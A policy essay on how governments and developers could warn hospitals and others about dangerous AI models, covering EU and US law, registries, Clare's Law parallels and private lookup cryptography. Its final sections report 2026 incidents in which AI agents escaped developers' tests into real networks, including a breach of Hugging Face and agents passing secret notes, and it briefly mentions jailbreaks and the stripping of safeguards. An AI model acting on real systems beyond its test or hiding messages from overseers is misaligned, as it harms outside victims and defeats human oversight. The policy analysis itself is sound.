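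The office would cost about $8 million a year, with 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one prevents a serious attack. The estimate assumes that most reports come from five to ten leading companies, and it would be too low for a scheme that also had to track thousands of altered copies of W.

The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report certain test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026 uses the word "clearinghouse", as O'Brien and colleagues did for their coordinator, but his clearinghouse handles software flaws. It would take a report that a hospital's login page has a security flaw, but its remit does not mention reports that H is good at finding such flaws.

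### Reports that developers exchange

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses what developers should tell one another. It sorts a developer's information into three categories. The first, details of development and deployment such as training methods and planned models, goes only to the government. The second, information about risks and harms, and the third, information about measures that reduce them, also go to other participating developers and independent experts. A report on an AI system that had written malware would describe what the system did without revealing how the company trained it.

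Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between these categories is not always clear. A technique that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may also make it a better product, and its inventor will want to keep it from competitors.

Developers receive reports only if they contribute them. This reciprocity rule rewards participation and stops a company from collecting its rivals' safety findings while hiding its own. It works less well for urgent warnings. If W's developer has never contributed, it would not hear about a fault that it could remove from its next release, and W's users and victims would suffer. A listing body could keep reciprocity for routine exchanges and drop it for anything serious enough to list.

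Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing the developer's name from reports to competitors and experts, so that honesty does not ruin its reputation. This suits the tier that includes other developers, who can use the test without the name, but it would defeat the purpose of a report to the safety officer's tier because she needs to know which developer is involved.

Incentives could also encourage developers to report. Under a voluntary scheme, they could put down a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. A law could protect them from liability arising from their reports and punish false ones. This protection would have to be narrow, so that a company that reports a dangerous fault is still responsible for the patients it harms by leaving the fault in place.

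Parts of this design now exist. European rules give regulators far more detail than anyone else gets, and California will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. Some leading developers also exchange findings through an industry body. But neither Kolt and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues set out a way to warn an ordinary customer about a particular model.

### Registries that anyone can search

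A customer could at least look up a model if governments kept a public register. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national registers of the most capable models. Before releasing such a model, developers would record its size, training data, test results and whether its weights are public, and they would check the entry twice a year. Companies that used an unregistered model would face fines.

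Almost all of this would stay confidential within the government. The public could search for a model and learn only whether its developer had registered it. McKernon and colleagues want to keep test results from people who might use them to cause harm, and they expect developers to resist a private register less.

The register would set no safety standards, so a dangerous model could be registered legally. One version of the proposal would nevertheless let developers display a "stamp of approval". A safety officer who saw that stamp on H might well think somebody had judged it safe. The search page would be much more useful to her with an extra field showing whether the body had listed the model. It would also need an entry for each version, but the proposal groups models into families and lets developers keep full details only for the most capable models in each family.

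### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the American executive order of June 2026 cover parts of the table.

| Recipient | In force | Later or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and security agencies | Serious incidents with the most capable models (EU, California) | New York's incident reports (January 2027); EU reports on high-risk systems (from December 2027); US review before release (voluntary) |
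| Hosts and companies that build on the model | Technical documentation (EU) | EU notices about faulty high-risk systems (from December 2027) |
| Defenders of likely targets | Nothing specific | US clearinghouse for software flaws (voluntary) |
| Other developers | Nothing specific | US test results, at the government's discretion |
| People at risk | Nothing specific to a dangerous model | EU notice that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them (from December 2027) |
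| The public | Summaries of risk assessments at release (California) | EU database of high-risk systems (from December 2027) |

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the warning that the safety officer wants. It imposes special duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and emergency medical triage. Under Article 20, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) that has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules must at once repair, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities as well. Under Article 26, a deployer that sees such a risk must tell the provider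 or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system.

If the hospital's software were high-risk, the provider would normally be the supplier rather than W's developer. This is sensible, because the supplier knows who its customers are. But the supplier might not know that W is dangerous, and Article 20 does not require W's developer to inform the supplier.

None of this applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main group of high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the duties for AI in regulated products, such as certain medical devices, to August 2028. Software that only summarises notes and drafts messages may never count as high-risk.

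The Act also creates a database of high-risk systems. Most entries will be public and will give the provider's name, the system's purpose and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. A safety officer will be able to see that a product has been recalled, but may not find out which model it contains or what went wrong. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, although the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Omnibus reduced the information they must enter.

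Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those inside H and W, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

The Code's *Model Documentation Form* is a working example of tiered disclosure. It marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build systems on the model. The supplier would be a downstream provider, but the hospital would not. All three groups get the model's name, its release date and the names of any models it is based on. The AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while the others get a range. The AI Office and national authorities can also see how the developer trained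 the model and how much energy this took.

Downstream providers should get their items without asking. The authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests them, and each request has to state its legal basis and purpose. In the six-tier table the order is reversed, and regulators are told first. Putting downstream providers first is reasonable for routine paperwork, which they need every day and the AI Office needs only during an inquiry.

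Where a developer distributes files, the form suggests a secure hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters it. The authorities can ask for this code, but the form does not mark it for downstream providers. That seems wrong for a warning scheme, because downstream providers are the ones who would want to check whether the copy on their server is the version that a warning describes.

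The form also has no box for dangerous capabilities, and the closest it has is a description of the uses that the developer intends or forbids. The supplier can ask for more. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers who sign the Code to answer such requests within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the supplier needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Trade secrets remain protected. This is the closest any duty now in force comes to a right to ask, but it belongs to companies that build on the model, and the developer writes the answer.

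W's developer may have no duty to inform the supplier. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation rules unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The exemption assumes that anyone can inspect an open model. A small supplier can download W and look at the numbers, but it won't learn from them that W can break into a hospital.

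Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties to the government. Those who sign the Code must give the AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). They must also report serious incidents, within two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to hospitals.

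### The United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

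The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a theft of weights or a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single event. A message from H that made one patient double a dose would not count, nor would a laboratory's finding that H can break into hospital networks, if nobody had yet used it to do so.

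SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, although they may remove trade secrets and details whose publication would weaken security. The safety officer could read a summary of how H's developer assessed its risks at release, but she would not necessarily hear about anything discovered later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's ordinary one, but as in California, the reports go to a government.

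The executive order of 2 June 2026 contains two separate schemes. The first is a clearinghouse that coordinates searches for software flaws, checks the findings and helps to distribute fixes (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Banks, utilities, AI companies and security companies will use it, but officials declined to name the participants (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026).

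Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to repair a flaw. When it launched, the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had already objected that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk, FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to repair first.

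That would be useful to a hospital. If H finds a flaw in the hospital's records software, the hospital can install the repair without hearing about H. But this protects the hospital only against flaws that somebody has found and repaired, and it can't help the hospital decide whether to buy H.

The order's second scheme is a review of new models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government can share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention customers. It rules out compulsory licensing and gives nobody a right to sue for a warning. Officials finished the detailed framework in August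 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Congress could give the review a firmer legal basis. A bipartisan draft in June would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By 4 December there were three major proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place, Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None is law. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A hospital might then recover its losses after an attack, but that would not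 give it a warning in time to prevent the attack.

### Open-weight models and the American review

The government's review reportedly excludes all open-weight models. Officials told leading AI companies this at a private meeting on 4 August, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption also covers models from American companies. H could therefore go through the review while W, with the same capability, was released to the public without it.

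One argument for the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also strip safeguards from hosted models, sometimes by fine-tuning them. They can, but the developer of a hosted model can watch for this and close the account. A better answer is that the review tests what a model can do, and W's skill at breaking into networks is worth knowing about whether or not its safeguards hold.

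Under the exemption, the National Security Agency can still test W by downloading the weights once they are public, but the government loses the 30 days before release. Those days matter more for W than for H because they are the only time when W's developer could still decide not to publish, or when hospitals could make repairs before attackers had a copy.

After release, the most useful recipients would be the companies that distribute and run W. MacCarthy points out that most people would have to get an open model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud company's computers, and that American law can reach both. He wants to use this to enforce bans, but it would work equally well for warnings, since a few dozen companies could pass a notice to a large share of W's users. No American rule now in force requires anyone to send these companies a notice.

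## Answering a third party's request

Since no law requires anyone to warn the safety officer about W, she would have to ask. An office that answered her would have to take the request, check who she is and why she wants to know, and match the product to an entry in the record. It would then decide whether she can use the information to protect anyone. If so, it would tell her under suitable conditions. It would also log the answer and write again if the answer changes. British police already follow most of these steps for requests about people, and their results show which steps go wrong.

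### From the question to the answer

The safety officer knows the name of the product and its supplier, but she may not know which model it uses, and the record lists models. A partner can usually supply the subject's names, date of birth and past addresses requested on the Clare's Law form. The office needs the model's name and version and, for a downloaded model like W, the hash of the file on the supplier's server. The officer can demand these in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the office could write to it directly, but that would reveal that somebody had asked. Some requests will come from the supplier's own employees, so the office should get the requester's consent first, as British police do before they approach a partner.

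In urgent cases, the warning should come before the paperwork is finished. A few days' delay does no harm if the hospital is only comparing offers, but if the software is already writing to patients and its model gets doses wrong, somebody should ring the hospital that afternoon.

Under the Home Office's guidance on Clare's Law, a social worker, health visitor or teacher may vouch for an applicant who has no identity papers. If nobody can confirm the applicant's identity, the police disclose nothing, but they still check the history of the person the applicant asked about and can act on what they find. An AI office could confirm a hospital safety officer's identity by ringing back through the hospital's switchboard. If a nurse describes a bad message but won't give her name, the office would not give her the file, but she has still supplied evidence.

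Many people who ask wouldn't need to identify themselves, because the office can repeat a public listing to anyone. Identity matters when the listing is not yet public, or when someone wants more than the public entry contains.

Matching is easy for H as long as the developer reports its changes, which is necessary because the same product name can cover a different model next week. The office matches exact copies of W by comparing hashes, but altered copies need other methods. The office should treat "not enough information to tell" as a separate result from "no match". The Home Office guidance puts both in its "no concern" category, which covers a man with no relevant history and also a man about whom the police know too little to judge.

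Sometimes the office will have evidence about a system but no decision yet. If it tells the hospital that H is under review, H's developer suffers much of the damage of a listing before getting a hearing. Saying only that H is not listed would be true, but a patient may be hurt as a result. If the danger is grave, the office can list H provisionally. In other cases, it could state in every negative answer that it does not comment on reviews in progress, so that nobody can infer from the statement whether a particular system is under review.

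The office then asks what the person could do with the information and refuses the technical file to someone like a rival's sales manager, who can't protect anyone with it. British police may similarly leave out the details of an offence if the recipient can take precautions without them.

Confidentiality terms can themselves cause harm. Hadjimatheou (2025), in *Clare's Law 10 years on*, found that strict agreements left some victims isolated and frightened, under threat of prosecution if they told anyone what they had learned. Hadjimatheou recommends letting them talk to a relative, a counsellor or another person they trust. A strict agreement would make even less sense for the safety officer, who can't replace the software without telling the doctors and the IT department. The office should limit what she can use the information for, but let her decide whom to tell in the hospital.

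Police record word for word what they tell the recipient and file a report on every case, including those that end without a disclosure. From those reports, they can see when several people have asked about the same man. Similarly, if nine hospitals ask about one AI product within two weeks, the office should test it even if nobody has listed it.

The log also lets the office correct old answers. British police advise an applicant who gets a negative answer to stay vigilant and report new concerns, which puts the work on the applicant. That is weak protection against a system whose developer can replace the model overnight. The office should put an expiry date on each answer and write to everyone whose answer has changed, including when it removes a listing. To do this, it must keep a list of which hospitals use which systems. An attacker would find that list very useful, so the office should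 delete each entry once the hospital stops using the system.

### How the British schemes perform

*Child Sex Offender Review (CSOR) Public Disclosure Pilots* (Kemshall, Wood and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the trial of the child scheme, which four police forces ran for a year from September 2008. Later figures for Clare's Law come from several sources and aren't fully consistent.

| Scheme and period | Requests | Disclosures |
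|---|---|---|
| Child scheme, four police areas, 2008–09 | 585 enquiries, of which 315 became applications | 21 (7% of applications) |
| Child scheme, Scottish pilot, 36 weeks | 53 enquiries | 11 (21% of enquiries) |
| Clare's Law, right to ask, year to March 2019 | 6,496 | 40% of requests |
| Clare's Law, right to ask, year to March 2024 | No matching total | 15,448 |

*An exploration of third party disclosure and outcomes in registered sex offenders* gives the Scottish figures, and the government's *Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme factsheet* gives those for 2019. Coyle (2024), in *Clares Law*, reported the 2024 figure from the Office for National Statistics. That figure was up from 9,829 a year earlier, and police made another 9,057 disclosures to people who had not asked.

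In the four-force pilot, police handled 15 applications for each disclosure about child sexual offences. They made 11 further disclosures about other matters. Kemshall and colleagues studied 159 application forms and found that about half the applicants were acting on rumours or other second-hand information, while 18% had no particular concern, so the low share of disclosures is not evidence that police were hiding things. In 43 of the 159 cases, police disclosed nothing but took another protective step, such as a referral to social services. The requests therefore gave police useful information more often than they led to a disclosure. An AI office should expect a similar pattern and have investigators ready to follow up.

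People who ask about a partner tend to know more. In Hadjimatheou's survey, 69% of respondents already knew something about the partner's history of abuse, and 70% of that group learned something new from the disclosure. This probably explains some of the gap between 7% and 40%.

A hospital that asks for the same information in two places should get the same answer, but Clare's Law has not produced consistent decisions across police forces. The Naturewatch Foundation's *Act to Protect* (2026), a campaign report on animal cruelty and domestic abuse, collected replies from 41 of the 43 forces. Those forces received about 75,000 applications a year through both routes together, and the share that led to a disclosure ranged from 14% in one force to 57% in another. Policing Insight described an even wider range in earlier government data, from about 5% to 75%. Local populations are unlikely to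 differ that much. In *Domestic Abuse* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Natalie Fleet acknowledged the inconsistency and promised police a digital tool to help them decide. A single national office would avoid the problem, but the European Union might not, because it has 27 sets of national authorities.

Some errors in handling requests lead to harm. Wiltshire Police rechecked 3,778 Clare's Law applications from 2015 to 2023 after finding failures linked to one member of staff. According to Salisbury Radio's *Urgent review into more than 3,500 Clare's Law disclosures completed*, they found 33 failures. Fourteen were administrative, and in 17 the police had either researched the case inadequately or not disclosed something they should have. The other two had led to people being harmed. The failures affected fewer than 1% of applications, but if Wiltshire resembled the country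 as a whole in 2019, most applications involved nothing to disclose, and the error rate was higher among those that did. Hadjimatheou's survey found that police had refused about 5% of respondents on illegitimate grounds, for example because the partner was himself a police officer.

Delays are long by the standards of software. The pilot's applications took 30 days on average, excluding four extreme cases, against a limit of 45. A scheme can get faster as it grows. Under Scotland's version of Clare's Law, the share of applications that took more than 45 days fell from 9.1% to 2.8% (206 of 7,296) in the three years to 2024/25, while the number of applications nearly doubled, according to Police Scotland. But even 30 days may be too long, because a hospital may sign a contract sooner and H may have a new version by then.

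In the Clare's Law pilot, handling one case from enquiry to disclosure cost police forces between £672 and £1,499, excluding set-up. Demand for the scheme grew more than fourfold between 2019 and 2025, reaching 58,000 applications in 2024, and Hadjimatheou reports that some forces have begun to use AI to search records and draft disclosures. An AI office could not afford to have staff interview everyone who buys software, so it would need to automate simple lookups and keep its staff for unpublished listings, doubtful matches and requests for detail.

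### Files that visitors may read but not copy

Some people need the detail. For example, the hospital's security engineer might want the laboratory's whole test report on W, but that report would help an attacker just as much. The United States has had to handle similar files since the 1990s.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act require plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan. The plan estimates how much of the chemical could escape in a worst-case accident, how far it would travel, and how many people live within that distance. Neighbours have good reason to read these plans. The EPA intended to put them online, but the FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets.

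Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act blocked the release of the accident scenarios under freedom-of-information law for a year. In that time, officials had to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of public access and write rules accordingly.

Those rules are in part 1400 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They provide for at least 50 reading rooms across the country. A visitor who shows government-issued photo identification and signs in may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, wherever the plants are. Visitors who prove where they live or work may also read the files on plants that could affect their local emergency-planning district. Visitors can take notes but can't photocopy anything.

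In March 2024 the EPA adopted a further rule that let people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant ask its operator about the hazards. A year later the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule.

The monthly quota works because there are about 12,000 plants, so one person reading ten files a month would need a century to see them all. A quota would protect the AI files much less if the record of dangerous AI systems had 200 entries, because the same person would finish in 20 months, and two people sharing the work would need ten.

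The ban on copying has a similar weakness, because a jailbreak may be a single paragraph that a visitor could write in a notebook and take away. Nobody can memorise 300 pages of test results, so a reading room could work for the long technical reports if the office first removed any short recipe and admitted only people who defend likely targets.

An online indicator, another part of the chemical rules, would serve most requesters better. A person enters an address and learns whether it might be in the danger zone of at least one plant, without seeing the scenarios. An AI equivalent would let a hospital enter the products it uses and learn whether a listing affects any of them.

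### Identifiers for AI agents

So far the hospital has been asking about software it wants to buy, but it may also have to deal with systems that other people run. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, asks the hospital for a patient's records on behalf of an insurer. The hospital's software has seconds to decide whether to interact with the agent.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. The insurer's agent would present its identifier when it contacted the hospital, whose software could use it to look up the system's safety certificates, its incident history, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan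 and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, such as those that make payments or contact people.

An incident history is only as reliable as the link between the identifier and the system. An agent's operator could copy the identifier of a well-behaved system. A digital signature can prevent that, because only the rightful holder has the secret key needed to produce it. The signature proves only who issued the identifier, though, and the issuer may still have described the system wrongly. Operators could also drop an identifier with a bad history and register a new one, so the lookup should include incidents involving the same model and the same operator.

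H's developer could attach identifiers to everything H does, because it runs every copy. Someone who runs W at home can leave the identifier off. The hospital could refuse to release records to any agent without one, which would give honest operators a reason to adopt identifiers. This policy would not stop an agent that breaks in and takes the records without requesting them.

### Lookups that hide the question

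Automated lookups create a privacy problem. If the hospital checks every product and agent with the office, the office learns what the hospital runs and whom it deals with. Suppliers might also object to the government keeping a record of when customers had doubts about them.

Browser makers faced this problem years ago. Google's Safe Browsing service keeps a list of dangerous web addresses, and a browser can check a page against it without sending Google the address. In the standard design, the browser computes a hash of the address and compares the first 32 bits (the prefix) with a list of prefixes stored on the user's computer. Usually there is no match, and the browser sends nothing. If there is a match, the browser sends Google only the prefix, which many addresses share. Google returns the full hashes that begin with that prefix, and the browser makes the final comparison itself.

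The same design would hide much less about AI models, because there are far fewer of them. A 32-bit prefix has about 4.3 billion possible values. If there are three million public model files, hardly any would share a prefix, and an office with a catalogue of the files could tell which one the hospital had asked about. Shortening the prefix to 12 bits would make the hospital's question reasonably private, because there would be only 4,096 possible values and about 730 files would share each one.

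Anyone could get the whole list by asking about all 4,096 prefixes. If the record contained 8,000 hashes, copies included, each prefix would return about two of them. By comparing those hashes with the public files, they could work out which models the office considered dangerous. A hospital could treat the list as a warning, but someone who wants to break into hospitals could use it to choose a model.

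A cryptographic method can hide the question while protecting most of the list. The office has a secret number *b*, and publishes each listed hash *h* only in the scrambled form *h<sup>b</sup>*. (The arithmetic takes place in a special number system, where nobody can feasibly work backwards to *b*.) The lookup then has three steps:

1. The hospital's computer picks its own secret number *a* and sends *h<sup>a</sup>*.
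2. The office raises this to the power *b* and returns *h<sup>ab</sup>*, without learning *h*.
3. The hospital's computer removes *a*, which leaves *h<sup>b</sup>*, and looks for that value in the published list.

Google has used a similar method to let people check whether their passwords have leaked. The hospital needs the office's help with each new file, so the office can limit the number of questions even though it can't read them.

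A limit still won't stop a patient attacker with many accounts. Suppose an attacker wants to check the 5,000 most popular open-weight models every month, and the office allows each verified person ten questions a month. The attacker would need 500 verified identities, which is expensive but within reach of a criminal group that buys stolen ones. If anonymous users could ask without limit, the attacker would need only one laptop.

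The simplest defence is to keep unpublished listings out of the anonymous lookup, so that bulk queries return only what the office has already published. Verified hospitals could still ask about unpublished listings. The office could limit the number of questions and have staff investigate unusual patterns, such as an account that works through a catalogue in alphabetical order instead of checking the 40 products in a hospital's inventory.

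Private lookups also prevent the office from noticing that nine hospitals are worried about the same product, and from writing to them when a listing changes. A hospital's computer could repeat the private lookup every day to catch new listings. The office should also offer the ordinary route, in which askers identify themselves, to anyone who has seen the system do something wrong, because that is when the office most needs to know who is asking and why.

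### What "no record found" means

Most lookups would find nothing. What the asker should conclude from that depends on *p*, the probability, before the lookup, that the system is dangerous, and on the coverage *c*, the share of dangerous systems in circulation that a lookup would find.

Take 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, so *p* is 10%, and assume that the record contains no safe ones. If coverage is 90%, the lookup finds 90 of the dangerous systems. The remaining 910 systems get a negative answer, and 10 of them are dangerous, or about 1.1%. If coverage is only 30%, the lookup finds 30, and 70 dangerous systems remain among 970, or about 7.2%. In general, the probability that a system is dangerous after a negative answer is

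*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

The numerator is the chance that a system is dangerous and missing from the record, and the denominator is the chance of a negative answer.

| Probability of danger before the lookup | After "no record", coverage 90% | After "no record", coverage 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 41.2% |

The bottom row applies to someone who already has a strong reason to worry, perhaps because the software has told a patient to double a dose. Even with 90% coverage, a negative answer leaves her with a risk of one in eleven. With 30% coverage, a negative answer should barely change her estimate. If the initial risk is 10%, coverage has to reach about 53% for a negative answer to halve it.

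The office can estimate its coverage by collecting cases of dangerous systems that others discovered, for instance through incident reports, and checking how many of them a lookup would have found beforehand. If the lookup would have found 12 out of 40, coverage is about 30%, though with such a small sample it could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. If a system had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the lookup, and the lookup finds nothing, the remaining chance is between about 6% and 8%. This rough estimate is good enough, provided that the 40 systems are typical of the dangerous ones in use. The office should make separate estimates for hosted and open-weight systems, since its coverage of hosted systems will probably be much higher.

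Withholding answers also lowers coverage. If the office gave the British non-answer to half the patients who asked about listed systems, effective coverage for patients would fall from 90% to 45%, and the remaining risk would rise from 1.1% to 5.8%. A patient could not tell whether the system was unlisted or the office had withheld its listing. This is a good reason to give everyone who asks at least the public entry once it exists.

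A general disclaimer, like the one British police have to give, may not be enough to stop people from relying on a negative answer. Hadjimatheou found that police had wrongly told some applicants there was nothing to disclose, and that some of them took false reassurance from it and later suffered terrible abuse. In the earlier pilot, 35 of the 43 applicants whom the researchers interviewed heard that there was nothing to disclose about child sexual offending, and some found this reassuring. The office should state what it searched for, how much it is likely to have missed, and what the asker can do next. If the safety officer asked about the copy of W on the supplier's server, it might write:

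> We searched our record on 3 December 2026 and did not find the exact model file whose hash you sent us. We have not tested the file, and we do not know whether it is based on a model we have listed. We estimate that our record contains about three in ten of the dangerous open-weight systems now in use, so this result is only weak evidence that the file is safe. We do not comment on reviews in progress. Before you use the software with patients, we advise asking the supplier which model it started from, what it changed, and who has tested the result. If the software has already done something that worries you, we need to know today. This answer expires on 3 January 2027. If we list the file before then, we will ring you.

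On a web page, the office should show the same text without a green tick beside it. It should also forbid suppliers from quoting a negative answer in their advertising, because a buyer who sees "not on the government's list of dangerous systems" will probably read it as an endorsement.

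## Warning affected parties without waiting for a request

A safety officer who asks about H already suspects something may be wrong. Suppose instead that H's developer is testing how well H attacks computers, and H gets out of the test and into a hospital's real network. The hospital never bought H and its staff notice nothing, so they have no reason to ask about it. The only record of what happened is in the developer's logs.

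Several organisations were in roughly this position in 2026. Warning them took six steps:

1. Detect the problem, usually by searching the logs for actions on other people's computers.
2. Identify the victim, which may mean working out who owns an internet address or a stolen password.
3. Find a contact, meaning a person at that organisation who can act on the warning.
4. Say what happened and what to do about it.
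5. Confirm receipt, and try another route if nobody replies.
6. Publish, once the victim has had a chance to protect itself.

A body that keeps a record of dangerous systems would follow the same steps to warn a listed system's users, except that it would already know about the danger.

Developers can take these steps quickly when outsiders misuse a hosted model. In September 2025 Anthropic began to suspect that hackers were using its Claude models to attack around 30 companies and government agencies. It spent the next ten days closing the hackers' accounts, warning targets "as appropriate" and working with the authorities, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). The 2026 cases took longer because the developers were running the models themselves for tests and training, and did not realise that the models were acting on real systems.

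| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July (from 9 July in some accounts) | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July |
| A fourth incident in Anthropic's tests | January | August | August or September | September |
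| OpenAI's agent at an Australian health portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face, whose site distributes many open-weight models, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs.

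OpenAI gave its own dates in a technical report on 26 August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

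Other accounts give slightly different dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dated the customer enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dated the attack from 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's reconstruction. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure to between 11 and 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, also starts from 11 July. Both start dates may be right, since OpenAI's report says the agents took over another company's application on 9 July and later used it as a base for the attack.

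In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. According to the later technical report, nothing about the alert of 19 July pointed to Hugging Face, though a reader of the statement could easily conclude that OpenAI had found the break-in by itself. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

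The accounts are compatible if OpenAI noticed trouble in its own network and Hugging Face supplied the evidence that linked it to the break-in. When the companies spoke on 16 or 17 July, neither knew that the other had related evidence. They found out three or four days later, and only because OpenAI asked for some credentials to be cancelled.

A shared office could make such matches on purpose. Victims would deposit the server names, addresses and account names found in their logs, and developers would check these against their own records. If Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name by 16 July, the match could have come that day. Companies reluctant to hand over raw logs could use the same kind of private lookup that lets a hospital ask about a model without revealing its question. This would not work if the intruder had been running W on their own computer, because no developer would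 have had matching records.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to detect the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same series of tests, and they advised that there was no need to stop the tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A phone call at that point could have prevented the harm.

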